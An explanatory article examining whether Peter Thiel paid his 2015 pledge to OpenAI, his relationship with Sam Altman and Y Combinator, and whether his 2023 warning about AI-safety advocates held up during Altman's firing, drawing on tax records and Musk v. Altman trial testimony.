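# Peter Thiel's 2015 OpenAI pledge and his later relations with Sam Altman

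## How did Thiel and Altman become allies, and how did that lead to OpenAI?

Peter Thiel is a German-American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. In 2004 he became Facebook's first outside investor, and since 2005 he has invested largely through Founders Fund, a venture capital firm he set up with two former PayPal colleagues. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He and a group of researchers and investors launched it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with the mission, in the words of Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits all humanity". That month, OpenAI named Thiel as one of the funders who, it said, had together committed $1 billion. By then Thiel had been investing with Altman for more than three years.

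Thiel had been funding people who feared AI for even longer. From 2005 he gave money to the Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, founded it in 2000. He was one of the first people to make a career of AI safety, which is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophe or human extinction. His arguments found many readers in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Part of that movement gives priority to preventing AI catastrophe. In November 2023 Thiel reportedly warned Altman that people with such fears had too much influence inside OpenAI.

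Public documents cover only part of how Thiel and Altman came to work together. The main source for their private conversations is *The Optimist* (2025), the first biography of Altman, by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. She conducted more than 250 interviews, according to PrometheusRoot's directory of AI books. Thiel was one of the people she interviewed, and Kirkus Reviews quotes him telling her that "we should treat him [Altman] as more of a messiah figure". Her account of the friendship therefore draws directly on one of the two friends, but her reports of what they said to each other in private around 2014 must rest on someone's memory about ten years later.

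### The fund and the tips

Altman left Stanford in 2005, after two years, to build Loopt, a phone app that showed users where their friends were. Loopt was in the first group of companies funded by Y Combinator (YC), as Altman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. YC is a start-up programme that takes in young companies in batches and gives them a little money and a lot of advice in return for a share of each company. Each batch ends with a Demo Day, when the founders pitch to outside investors.

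Loopt never found enough users. The payment-card company Green Dot bought it in March 2012 for $43.4 million, though Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist* says it was "sold for parts". Altman received about $5 million from the sale. In April 2012, he and his brother Jack started a venture fund called Hydrazine Capital.

Hydrazine's first fund held $21 million. Altman put in a large part of his $5 million, and most of the total reportedly came from Thiel. If both statements are true, Thiel contributed between $10.5 million and about $18 million. *Sam Altman reveals the investing advice billionaire Peter Thiel gave him* (Fore, 2026) says only that Thiel was the fund's largest outside investor. Either way, Altman got his start as a professional investor with Thiel's money at 26, just after his only company had fizzled.

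Altman put about three quarters of the fund into YC companies. He had joined YC as a part-time partner in 2011, so he could watch the founders at work before most investors had met them, and Thiel now had a stake in the companies he picked. According to Hagey, Altman also pointed Thiel to a promising YC company each year: Airbnb, the home-rental site; Stripe, which handles online payments; and Zenefits, which sold software for managing staff benefits. Fortune's profile of Thiel (2014) listed Airbnb among the recent investments he had made either personally or through Founders Fund, but the claim that Altman prompted it comes from Hagey.

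In return, Thiel gave Altman capital and, by Altman's public account, taught him about investing. In *Welcome Peter*, a post on YC's website, Altman (2015) called Thiel one of the two people who had taught him the most about investing in start-ups. The other was Paul Graham, the YC co-founder who had backed Loopt. Fore reported that Altman named the same pair in a podcast interview in July 2026. The lesson he took from them was that the best investments are "almost never the ones that look really popular". That fits a little awkwardly with the tips, because Airbnb was already valued at more than $1 billion in 2011 and liking it didn't require a contrarian view. Still, Altman's two statements were made eleven years apart, the first before OpenAI existed, and they make Thiel's role as a teacher about the best-documented part of the relationship.

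### Stagnation and "hard tech"

Thiel also seems to have influenced Altman's view of technology. Thiel argued that since about 1970 progress had slowed sharply everywhere except in computing and communications, with energy, transport and much of medicine nearly at a standstill. Founders Fund made this complaint its slogan, saying that we wanted flying cars and got 140 characters (the maximum length of a tweet at the time). The theory implies that investors put too much money into apps and neglect companies that attempt something difficult in science or engineering.

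Loopt had been exactly the kind of company that Thiel was complaining about. When Altman succeeded Graham as YC's president in February 2014, he set out to fund far more start-ups, with an eventual goal of 1,000 a year, and to bring in a different kind, which he called "hard tech" and which included nuclear energy, aircraft, biotechnology and AI. He also invested his own money in hard tech, including the fusion company Helion, which he first backed in about 2015. By 2026 his Helion stake was worth $1.65 billion, according to a Forbes figure that Fore cites.

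Hagey traces this turn to Thiel's critique, which is plausible because the two match closely. In his written tribute, though, Altman credits Thiel with teaching him how to invest and does not mention stagnation. Altman had also studied computer science at Stanford and worked in its AI lab years before Hydrazine. Thiel is therefore unlikely to have introduced him to AI, though he may have persuaded him that it was a suitable field for an investor.

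### From Yudkowsky to DeepMind to Altman

Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Within a few years he had concluded that such a system would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to give it safe goals, and the institute changed course. Thiel began funding it in 2005. Thiel, at least, has since turned against Yudkowsky. Gizmodo, which mentions the earlier funding, reported on recordings of a lecture in which Thiel gave Yudkowsky as an example of a modern Antichrist, "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, a review of Hagey's book, calls Thiel a mentor of both Altman and Yudkowsky, though he was probably more a patron than a mentor to Yudkowsky.

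In 2010, Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, a new London company that aimed to build general AI, a machine able to learn any task instead of one narrow skill. Few investors would back the idea, but Thiel invested $2.25 million. In January 2014, Google, one of the world's richest corporations, bought DeepMind, then the most ambitious AI lab. According to Hagey, Thiel and Altman discussed DeepMind. In February 2014, the month he took over YC, Altman published a blog post titled "AI".

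Google's purchase, Altman's post and Thiel's support for the Singularity Institute are all publicly known. Yudkowsky's introduction comes from Hagey's reporting, with some support from Altman, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. (Altman was partly needling Yudkowsky, who by then wanted AI development stopped.) Hagey is the only source for the conversations between Thiel and Altman, and the case that Thiel helped bring about OpenAI, rather than merely being its founder's friend, depends on them. The dates don't show whether Thiel influenced Altman, because Google's purchase was big news in Silicon Valley and Altman, a former AI student who had just been put in charge of YC, would surely have noticed it without help.

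Altman's 2014 post also doesn't read as if Thiel, Yudkowsky's patron, had alarmed him. Frontpage reproduces a March 2026 Hacker News thread that quotes several lines from the post. Altman wrote that chess computers have no intuition and merely search an enormous number of positions very fast. The best outcome he could think of was one in which "computers get really good at doing, and humans get really good at thinking". He added that if nobody ever worked out how to make computers creative, people and machines would divide the labour quite naturally.

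A year later Altman sounded very different. In two posts from early 2015, reproduced in the forum post *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He also now considered it "very possible" that human creativity simply emerges from a small number of algorithms running with a lot of computing power, in which case it would offer people no lasting refuge. Thiel may have moved him towards Yudkowsky's position, as may *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the dangers of advanced AI, which Altman recommended in the first post.

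Altman's emails to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, show what he decided to do about the danger. They became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. This email does seem to link Google's purchase of DeepMind to OpenAI, because Altman was worried about Google, and Google's strength in AI owed a good deal to DeepMind, which Thiel had helped to start. Thiel therefore made a real, though accidental, contribution to OpenAI's founding, regardless of anything he may have said to Altman.

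### The part-time partner

Meanwhile Thiel, who had backed Altman as a protégé since 2012, took a formal role at least nominally under him. On 10 March 2015, about a week after the second of the posts on machine intelligence, Altman announced that Thiel was joining YC as one of its ten part-time partners, who advised its start-ups. YC did not normally take on anyone from another investment firm, because such a person could use inside information to invest in the best companies before anyone else. Altman made an exception on the condition that neither Thiel nor his investment entities invest in a company while it was in the programme or for three months after its Demo Day.

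Three months later, in June 2015, Altman used this arrangement as a model when he wrote to Musk about how OpenAI might work. He wanted Musk to do more than sit on the board, and he cited YC's part-time partners, particularly Thiel, a famous outsider who gave some of his time and lent his name. This is the strongest documentary evidence linking Thiel to the lab's planning, but it shows only that Altman saw him as an example of a useful kind of adviser, not that Thiel planned anything himself. Musk eventually took a bigger role than the model implied, as co-chair with Altman.

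Thiel's post at Y Combinator became awkward in 2016, when he endorsed Donald Trump for president and gave money to his campaign. Altman loudly opposed Trump, but when people in the industry pressed him to drop Thiel, who had supplied most of the money for Altman's first fund, he refused. "YC is not going to fire someone for supporting a major party nominee," he wrote that October, in tweets reproduced in BuzzFeed News' *Y Combinator Cuts Ties With Peter Thiel After Ending Part-Time Partner Program*. He also argued that shutting out opposing views leads to extremism.

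Thiel's role at Y Combinator (YC) ended without an announcement. According to Quartz, on 16 November 2017 the social network Gab, whose founder YC had expelled, pointed out on Twitter that somebody had added the line "Peter Thiel is no longer affiliated with Y Combinator" to Altman's old post welcoming Thiel. Three days later, Morris (2017), in *Y Combinator Has Quietly Cut Ties With Peter Thiel*, described the change against a background of a year of friction over Thiel's politics. Altman declined to comment.

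Politics may not have been the reason Thiel left. A source close to YC told BuzzFeed News that YC had closed its part-time partner programme in 2016. Some of the other part-time partners joined a new group of advisers called "experts", but Thiel did not, and nobody has said whether YC invited him. YC was still adding part-time partners in November 2016, so if the source had the year right, the programme closed in the last weeks of 2016. In February 2017 a YC partner, Kat Manalac, told the news site TechCrunch that Thiel was not a partner and "never has been", which contradicts Altman's announcement unless she meant a full partner. She also said that he would have no contact with one of YC's new projects, which would be an odd thing to say if he had already left. The code of the welcome post shows edits on 30 October 2017, possibly including the added line. Thiel's time at YC therefore ended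 between November 2016 and November 2017, at least eleven months after OpenAI had named him as a backer.

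## What did Thiel pledge in 2015, and did he pay?

Thiel was still a part-time partner at Y Combinator when OpenAI launched publicly on 11 December 2015. In its launch post, OpenAI (2015) named nine funders who "are donating to support OpenAI". Six were people: Altman, Musk, Thiel, OpenAI's first technology chief Greg Brockman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Jessica Livingston, a YC partner. The other three were Amazon's cloud-computing arm, the Indian IT company Infosys, and YC Research, a nonprofit that YC had spun out. OpenAI said that "these funders have committed $1 billion" in total, but that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years".

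OpenAI gave one total for all nine funders, without individual shares or payment dates, so readers could not tell how much Thiel had promised. The Future of Life Institute (2015), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, posted a copy of the announcement the same day. Its wording about the money is the same, so OpenAI has not shortened that passage since.

### Where the billion came from

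Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million, a tenth of that sum, according to OpenAI (2024), which published some of the founders' emails in response to Musk's lawsuit. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* summarizes an October 2015 email exchange, released at the trial, in which Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked about another $30 million over five years. Altman also hoped to sign up Bill Gates, and he expected Mark Zuckerberg to decline because Facebook had its own AI lab. The summary doesn't mention Thiel.

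In November, Musk told the others that they needed a much bigger number than their target "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and proposed announcing a $1 billion funding commitment. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes more of the text, in which he added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." On 8 December, while editing the announcement, he told Altman that its whole point was to attract top talent. So the figure was partly meant to help with recruiting, though Musk said he would back it.

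If Musk was going to make up any shortfall, OpenAI could truthfully announce $1 billion even if the other eight funders, including Thiel, had promised next to nothing. In a later court filing, OpenAI (2025) stated that Musk himself had "pledged $1 billion in donations", without mentioning the other funders in that sentence. OpenAI was countersuing Musk at the time and had a reason to make his promise look large, but his email supports the claim.

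Brockman, one of the nine funders, testified in May 2026 that he had initially promised $100,000 and had never paid it, according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. His promise was 0.01 per cent of the announced total, so we can't infer how much a funder promised from their place on the list.

By February 2016, two months after the launch, the private budget was back near the original target. Altman told Musk that month that OpenAI would need more than he had planned, to cover salaries and grow as fast as Musk wanted. According to The Verge, Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, while Altman would give $10 million a year and all other donors together $5 million a year. If everyone paid for three years, the total would be $105 million, with only $15 million of it coming from Thiel, Hoffman, Livingston, Amazon, Infosys and any newcomers combined. Whatever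 Thiel had said he would give, Altman and Musk were evidently not counting on a large sum from him in those years.

### What came in

Musk's complaints about OpenAI prompted the first proper check of how much money it had received. In March 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had donated about $100 million to the nonprofit. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) checked this claim against federal tax filings and documents from a state charity regulator. It found that the nonprofit had received $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021, or about 13 per cent of the founding pledge. Nearly all of it arrived before OpenAI launched a for-profit arm in 2019, and the nonprofit took in $3,066 in 2021.

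OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Its March 2024 post put Musk's contribution at less than $45 million and everyone else's at more than $90 million, and Brockman testified that the total was under $150 million. By May 2023 Musk had cut the amount he claimed to have given from $100 million to about $50 million, and under questioning at the trial he said that "in strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He had made quarterly donations and paid the rent on OpenAI's office.

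The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found he had sued too late, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The case made many financial records public, but because the verdict was about timing, it did not settle what OpenAI's first backers had promised.

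Those records and TechCrunch's reporting show whether most of the nine funders contributed. Musk gave the most. Altman lent OpenAI $3.75 million in its first year and then forgave the loan, which made a gift of about $3.8 million with interest. Hoffman gave several million dollars through his foundation, Aphorism. Amazon donated computing services, and Infosys confirmed a donation but would not disclose the amount. YC Research and Brockman gave nothing. TechCrunch could not find an amount for Livingston or Thiel.

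Musk had noticed the gap by November 2017. Brockman took notes of a conversation in which Musk complained that he had not expected to supply 70 per cent of the cash. "There are all these names on the website and they haven't contributed," Musk said, according to the notes, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). He didn't single out Thiel, and he had a reason to exaggerate because he was arguing that OpenAI would never raise the money it wanted. But his percentage was about right. According to an email from his money manager, he gave $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017, which is about 68 per cent of the roughly $46 million in revenue on OpenAI's tax returns for those years.

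The same figures leave roughly $15 million for everyone else in the first two years. The largest part was $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism and financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman's $3.8 million and the $1 million Hoffman sent through another YC-linked charity bring the total to $14.8 million, and Hoffman's foundation gave more in 2017. Some of Musk's rent payments may not have passed through OpenAI's accounts, which would leave a few million dollars more for other donors. Even so, there is little room for a large gift from Thiel in those two years.

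Open Philanthropy later gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy was part of the movement whose influence Thiel later complained about, and anyone can trace its donation.

OpenAI would have had good reason to call in any unpaid promises in 2018. Musk had suspended his quarterly donations the previous summer, which removed the guarantee behind the pledge. Altman testified that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring". It wanted to raise $100 million that year and got just under $50 million. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* lists the major donors as:

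- Hoffman's foundation
- Fidelity Charitable, which manages giving accounts for many clients
- Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve
- Moskovitz's foundation
- Amazon
- Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm

Thiel is not among them. OpenAI also did not mention him in a February 2018 post that welcomed six new donors, including Newell, and thanked Hoffman for giving more.

### Looking for Thiel's money

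TechCrunch found no record of Thiel giving OpenAI any money, and his venture capital firm did not reply to its questions.

Taken alone, this is weak evidence that he gave nothing. American charities must publish their tax returns, but they don't have to name their donors. TechCrunch could trace Hoffman's gifts because he made them through a foundation that files its own returns. If Thiel wrote OpenAI a personal cheque, there might be no public trace of it. His firm's silence is weak evidence too, since wealthy people's offices often ignore such questions. OpenAI also refused to discuss Brockman's contributions in 2023, and he turned out to have made none, which may slightly suggest that Thiel gave nothing either.

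A better approach is to subtract the donations already accounted for from the $133.2 million. TechCrunch attributed $75.8 million to donors other than Musk, and Musk has testified to $38 million, which leaves about $19 million for all the remaining donors together. That was a reasonable ceiling for Thiel's untraced giving until the trial, when an undisputed list of facts revealed the contributions OpenAI had received from people other than Musk between 2016 and 2020. PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018* reported that the second-largest was $20,008,279 from Newell in 2018. TechCrunch had counted Newell as zero because it did not know how much he gave.

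| Rough estimate | $ million |
|---|---|
| Donations to the OpenAI nonprofit through 2021 | 133.2 |
| Gifts that TechCrunch attributed to donors other than Musk | −75.8 |
| Musk's contributions, by his own testimony | −38.0 |
| Remainder before Newell | 19.4 |
| Newell's gift in 2018 | −20.0 |
| Remainder after Newell | −0.6 |

None of the sources published this subtraction, which combines figures that different people compiled for different purposes. The result can't be exactly right, because the gifts in the table already exceed the total without counting Infosys and Alameda, which both gave something. Probably some gifts appear twice, or the filings treat Musk's rent differently from the way he did. But the known gifts come within a million dollars of the total, so a big donation from Thiel on top of them would be hard to fit in.

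Thiel could still have given some of the money that TechCrunch traced, because it sometimes traced a gift only as far as a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that lets a person give anonymously. The donor pays money into the account and later recommends where it should go, and the recipient's records show a grant from the charity. In 2019 OpenAI received $30 million this way from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. TechCrunch included the sum in its $75.8 million because it had no evidence that Musk had ever used that foundation, but it did not learn who had supplied the money. In principle some or all of it could have been Thiel's, but nothing connects him to it.

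Fidelity Charitable gave OpenAI another $7.8 million between 2018 and 2020. TechCrunch seems to have left this out of the $75.8 million, since the other gifts it describes add up to that total, assuming Hoffman's foundation gave $5 million in each of 2017 and 2018. Musk is the more likely source of this money, because his foundation paid $18.7 million into Fidelity's fund in 2017 and 2018.

The only donation that TechCrunch mentioned in connection with Thiel was $100,000 that OpenAI received in 2018 from Donors Trust, a donor-advised fund popular with conservatives and libertarians. The only link is that Thiel is often counted among them, and the fund has many clients with similar politics. Even if the money was Thiel's, it would be a ten-thousandth of the founding pledge.

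Thiel also had little apparent reason to hide a gift to OpenAI. It had already announced him as a donor, and he had been supporting AI research through the Singularity Institute for a decade. But people use donor-advised funds for tax reasons and convenience as well as secrecy, so he could still have given through one. Thiel probably gave the nonprofit little or nothing, but nobody has shown that he gave nothing.

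The list of undisputed facts is the obvious place to look for a gift in Thiel's own name. PC Gamer's article about Newell doesn't mention Thiel, but it gives only Newell's entry from the list, so the omission means little. The Verge's summaries of the emails released during the first days of the trial mention Thiel as Altman's example of a useful part-time adviser, but give no sum for him.

It would also be wrong to say that Thiel broke his word, because it isn't known what he promised or when he was supposed to pay. He may have named a small figure, or agreed to lend his name and give something if OpenAI asked, since Musk's guarantee made either possible.

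### "Funder" and "investor"

Press reports almost immediately described the commitment as money already donated. On the day of the launch, Fortune (2015) wrote that OpenAI was backed by donations from Thiel and others, and referred to "the $1 billion donated". More than two years later, Fortune (2018) named Thiel among the people who had created OpenAI with Musk and wrote that the group had "formed with over $1 billion in donations". OpenAI's revenue up to the end of 2017 was less than a twentieth of $1 billion. TechCrunch found no gift from Thiel but still called him one of the "founding donors".

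OpenAI is partly to blame for this, because it wrote in 2015 that the nine "are donating", but at least two of them never did. Anyone who calls Thiel a funder based on that announcement is assuming that he paid.

"Investor" is a worse fit, because an investor gets a stake in return for money and the OpenAI nonprofit had no shares to sell. Hoffman's foundation, for example, donated to the nonprofit and separately invested $50 million in the for-profit company. Founders Fund bought OpenAI shares years later, but that doesn't make Thiel an investor in the 2015 nonprofit. The public documents do establish that OpenAI named him as a backer.

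## What did Thiel warn Altman about in 2023, and was he right?

Thiel may never have given OpenAI any money, but by November 2023 he was advising Altman about its staff. The two had dinner in Los Angeles that month, shortly before OpenAI's board fired Altman. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* opens with the dinner, and the *Wall Street Journal* ran a version of the scene in March 2025, about two months before the book came out.

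Thiel said Altman didn't understand how Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff", meaning the idea that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, which summarises the *Journal* excerpt. In Hagey's account, Thiel also thought that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI, and he predicted that "the AI safety people" would destroy it. Altman was unimpressed and replied that Musk, who had warned about AI in similar terms, had left in 2018. Hagey mentions earlier dinners at which Thiel had said much the same, though many summaries describe a single warning. Hagey also reports that Thiel felt some guilt over having funded Yudkowsky's institute, which may be why he kept returning to the subject.

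She must have got this from someone who was at the table or heard about it afterwards. Thiel is an obvious possible source, because he gave her interviews, and so is Altman, whose impatience with the subject she describes. Neither man seems to have confirmed or denied the remarks in public, and no recording or note of them has come out, so the warning rests on one reporter's account. The account is believable, and even critics who think Thiel was wrong accept that he probably said it.

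Altman's reply rather missed the point. Musk did fear AI, but he left after the other founders refused to give him control. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) quotes Altman as calling Musk's departure a morale boost for employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach. A better example would have been the seven employees who left over safety and founded the rival lab Anthropic in 2021. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes a *New York Times* report that a senior scientist and other researchers in that group first asked the board to push Altman out, and left when they failed. So what Thiel described had already happened once, on a smaller scale.

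Thiel claimed that half of OpenAI's staff shared Yudkowsky's beliefs, that effective altruists were in charge and that safety advocates would wreck the company. None of these claims holds up well. The last came closest, as OpenAI nearly collapsed soon after the dinner, which made Thiel look prescient.

### The firing

On 17 November 2023, four of the OpenAI nonprofit's six directors removed Altman as chief executive and took Greg Brockman off the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They gave little public explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

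Much of their evidence came from Altman's own executives. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At board members' request, he had written a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Many of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

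Some of the complaints were about safety reviews. *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz's long response to the *Journal* excerpt, lists the main ones. Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. He also told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, could skip the panel, but the head lawyer denied saying so.

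Others had nothing to do with safety. Altman had not told the directors that he personally owned OpenAI's start-up fund, an arrangement he described as temporary and made for tax reasons. When Murati criticised his management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she wouldn't take her criticisms to the board. Toner has also complained that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

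In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published an academic paper that praised Anthropic for delaying its chatbot's release and contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had seemed to set off. Altman thought the paper had harmed OpenAI and wanted her off the board. According to Hagey, he told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should go, which McCauley had not said. Sutskever himself thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and he testified that at one point he had supported removing her. People familiar with the board's discussions told *Time* that the episode was one of several that convinced the four they couldn't supervise Altman, though it didn't set off the firing.

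Altman was back within five days. Most of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever and Murati, had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless he returned. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo kept his seat.

### Did half the staff believe it?

Nobody has published a survey of what OpenAI's employees thought about AI catastrophe, so the letter is the closest evidence available. About 700 people threatened to resign, according to Audioboom's summary of an interview with the journalist Gary Rivlin, and the company then had about 770 employees. If Thiel was right, half of the employees, or roughly 385, shared Yudkowsky's beliefs. Only about 70 employees didn't sign, so at least 315 of those 385, or four in five, demanded the return of Altman, whom safety advocates had supposedly just removed.

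The letter shows whom employees wanted in charge, but not what they thought about AI. They stood to make a great deal of money from a planned share sale, which the company's collapse would have ruined. Someone who feared AI might also have preferred to keep OpenAI working rather than send nearly all of its researchers to Microsoft. Sutskever, one of the most safety-minded people at the company, said he signed to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*.

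Whether Thiel was right depends largely on what he thought the staff believed. If he meant that they thought advanced AI could kill everyone, his figure of half may not be far off, since Altman himself had written much the same in 2015. But by 2023 Yudkowsky wanted the work stopped, and someone who fully agreed with him would be unlikely to take a job at OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, replied "if only!" to the claim about half the company.

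### Had effective altruists taken over?

Thiel had better grounds for worrying about the board. Two of the directors who voted to fire Altman had ties to effective altruism (EA). Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked donor to OpenAI, and McCauley had served on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's central charities.

But two of six board members can't remove a chief executive. They needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo, neither of whom had any known tie to the movement. Sutskever cared a great deal about AI safety, so Thiel might have counted him among "the AI safety people," but they would still have needed D'Angelo's vote.

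The EA-linked directors had also gained influence without gaining seats. Earlier in 2023 the board had nine members, and Mowshowitz counts five of them, not including Sutskever, as loyal to Altman. Reid Hoffman, Neuralink executive Shivon Zilis and former congressman Will Hurd then left. The remaining directors could not agree on replacements, so Toner and McCauley's share of the seats rose from two ninths to a third. Mowshowitz blames Altman for not filling the board with qualified allies, of whom he knew plenty, while he still had the votes.

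There is even less sign of a takeover below the board. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that, two days before the firing, OpenAI's leaders were worrying in a Slack channel about the press portraying them as "a bunch of effective altruists". A jury had just convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous supporter, of fraud. One senior executive wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence", meaning it should distance itself further from effective altruism. Effective altruists had some influence at OpenAI, but if they had been running the company, its executives would not have been discussing how to distance it from them.

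### Did safety advocates nearly destroy the company?

The board's conduct is the strongest evidence in Thiel's favour. The four directors planned the firing in confidential video calls and gave Altman no warning, because they expected him to undermine them if he found out. They counted on Murati's support and asked her to become interim chief executive, but they didn't tell her why they had fired Altman, and she soon turned against them. They gave everyone else almost no explanation, largely to protect her as a source.

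Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the remaining directors had also met Anthropic, a competitor, to discuss a merger in which it would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said he was "not excited" by the idea. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports his earlier testimony that Anthropic was excited, at least at first. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety, so anyone who already believed Thiel's theory could have taken the talks as proof.

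Toner's best-known remark also seems to fit it. When OpenAI's executives told her that the firing could destroy the company, she reportedly replied that this "would be consistent with the mission", and the employees quoted the phrase against the board in their letter. By her account, a company lawyer had been warning the directors that they might be breaching their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart. Her reply was tactless, but it was a defensible description of those duties, because the nonprofit's mission could in principle require giving up the company. It doesn't show that she wanted the company destroyed.

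The employees' threat to leave is what put OpenAI at risk. It was serious because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire all of them. McCauley testified that the directors also heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mowshowitz argues that Altman was willing to destroy the company and the board was not. This probably overstates Altman's control of the revolt, since many employees had their own reasons to sign. But the directors could have refused to bring him back and let the employees leave, as people trying to destroy OpenAI would have done.

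The safety advocates on the board helped cause a near-collapse, mostly by preparing badly for the reaction. Thiel had predicted that they would destroy OpenAI, but instead they lost most of their power over it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety there, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI closed both her team and a larger one that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control.

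### Safety or honesty?

Thiel's warning also implied that people who believed in AI catastrophe would turn on the company because of that belief. Readers of the same excerpt have disagreed about whether it supports him. The Decoder concluded that it made reports that safety concerns were central to the firing more credible. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, put more emphasis on power struggles.

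Mowshowitz went furthest, calling Thiel's story "paranoid and false." He complained that because the excerpt opened with the dinner, many readers would come away with a theory that the rest of it refuted. He thinks the board fired Altman for misconduct that would get any chief executive fired, above all lying to one director about what another had said. In his view, Altman's allies spread the story of a safety coup because EA had a bad reputation. Mowshowitz is sympathetic to the safety camp and has an interest in clearing it, but the later evidence mostly supports him.

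The former directors described the firing his way under oath. Toner testified that there was "no single cause" but "a pattern of behavior", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he told them. Both have an obvious reason to deny that ideology drove them. Murati is a more useful witness because she had no known ties to EA and had backed Altman's return. She testified that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, but they made these complaints before either company existed.

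OpenAI's own inquiry reached a similar conclusion about the motive. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing for the new board, which announced in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and put part of the dispute down to "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

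Safety had something to do with it, though. Two of the alleged falsehoods were about whether models had had a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a review and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be harmless. McCauley said the directors doubted their control over the for-profit company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever said that Altman's conduct was not conducive to any grand goal, including creating safe general AI.

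In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Some directors took the documents as proof that a man whose job "entrusted him with the future of humanity" could not be trusted, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). They thought OpenAI's product could be catastrophic, which probably made them less willing than the directors of an ordinary software company to keep a chief executive who told people what they wanted to hear. Thiel was right that such beliefs mattered at OpenAI, but the complaints came largely from executives who worked with Altman every day.

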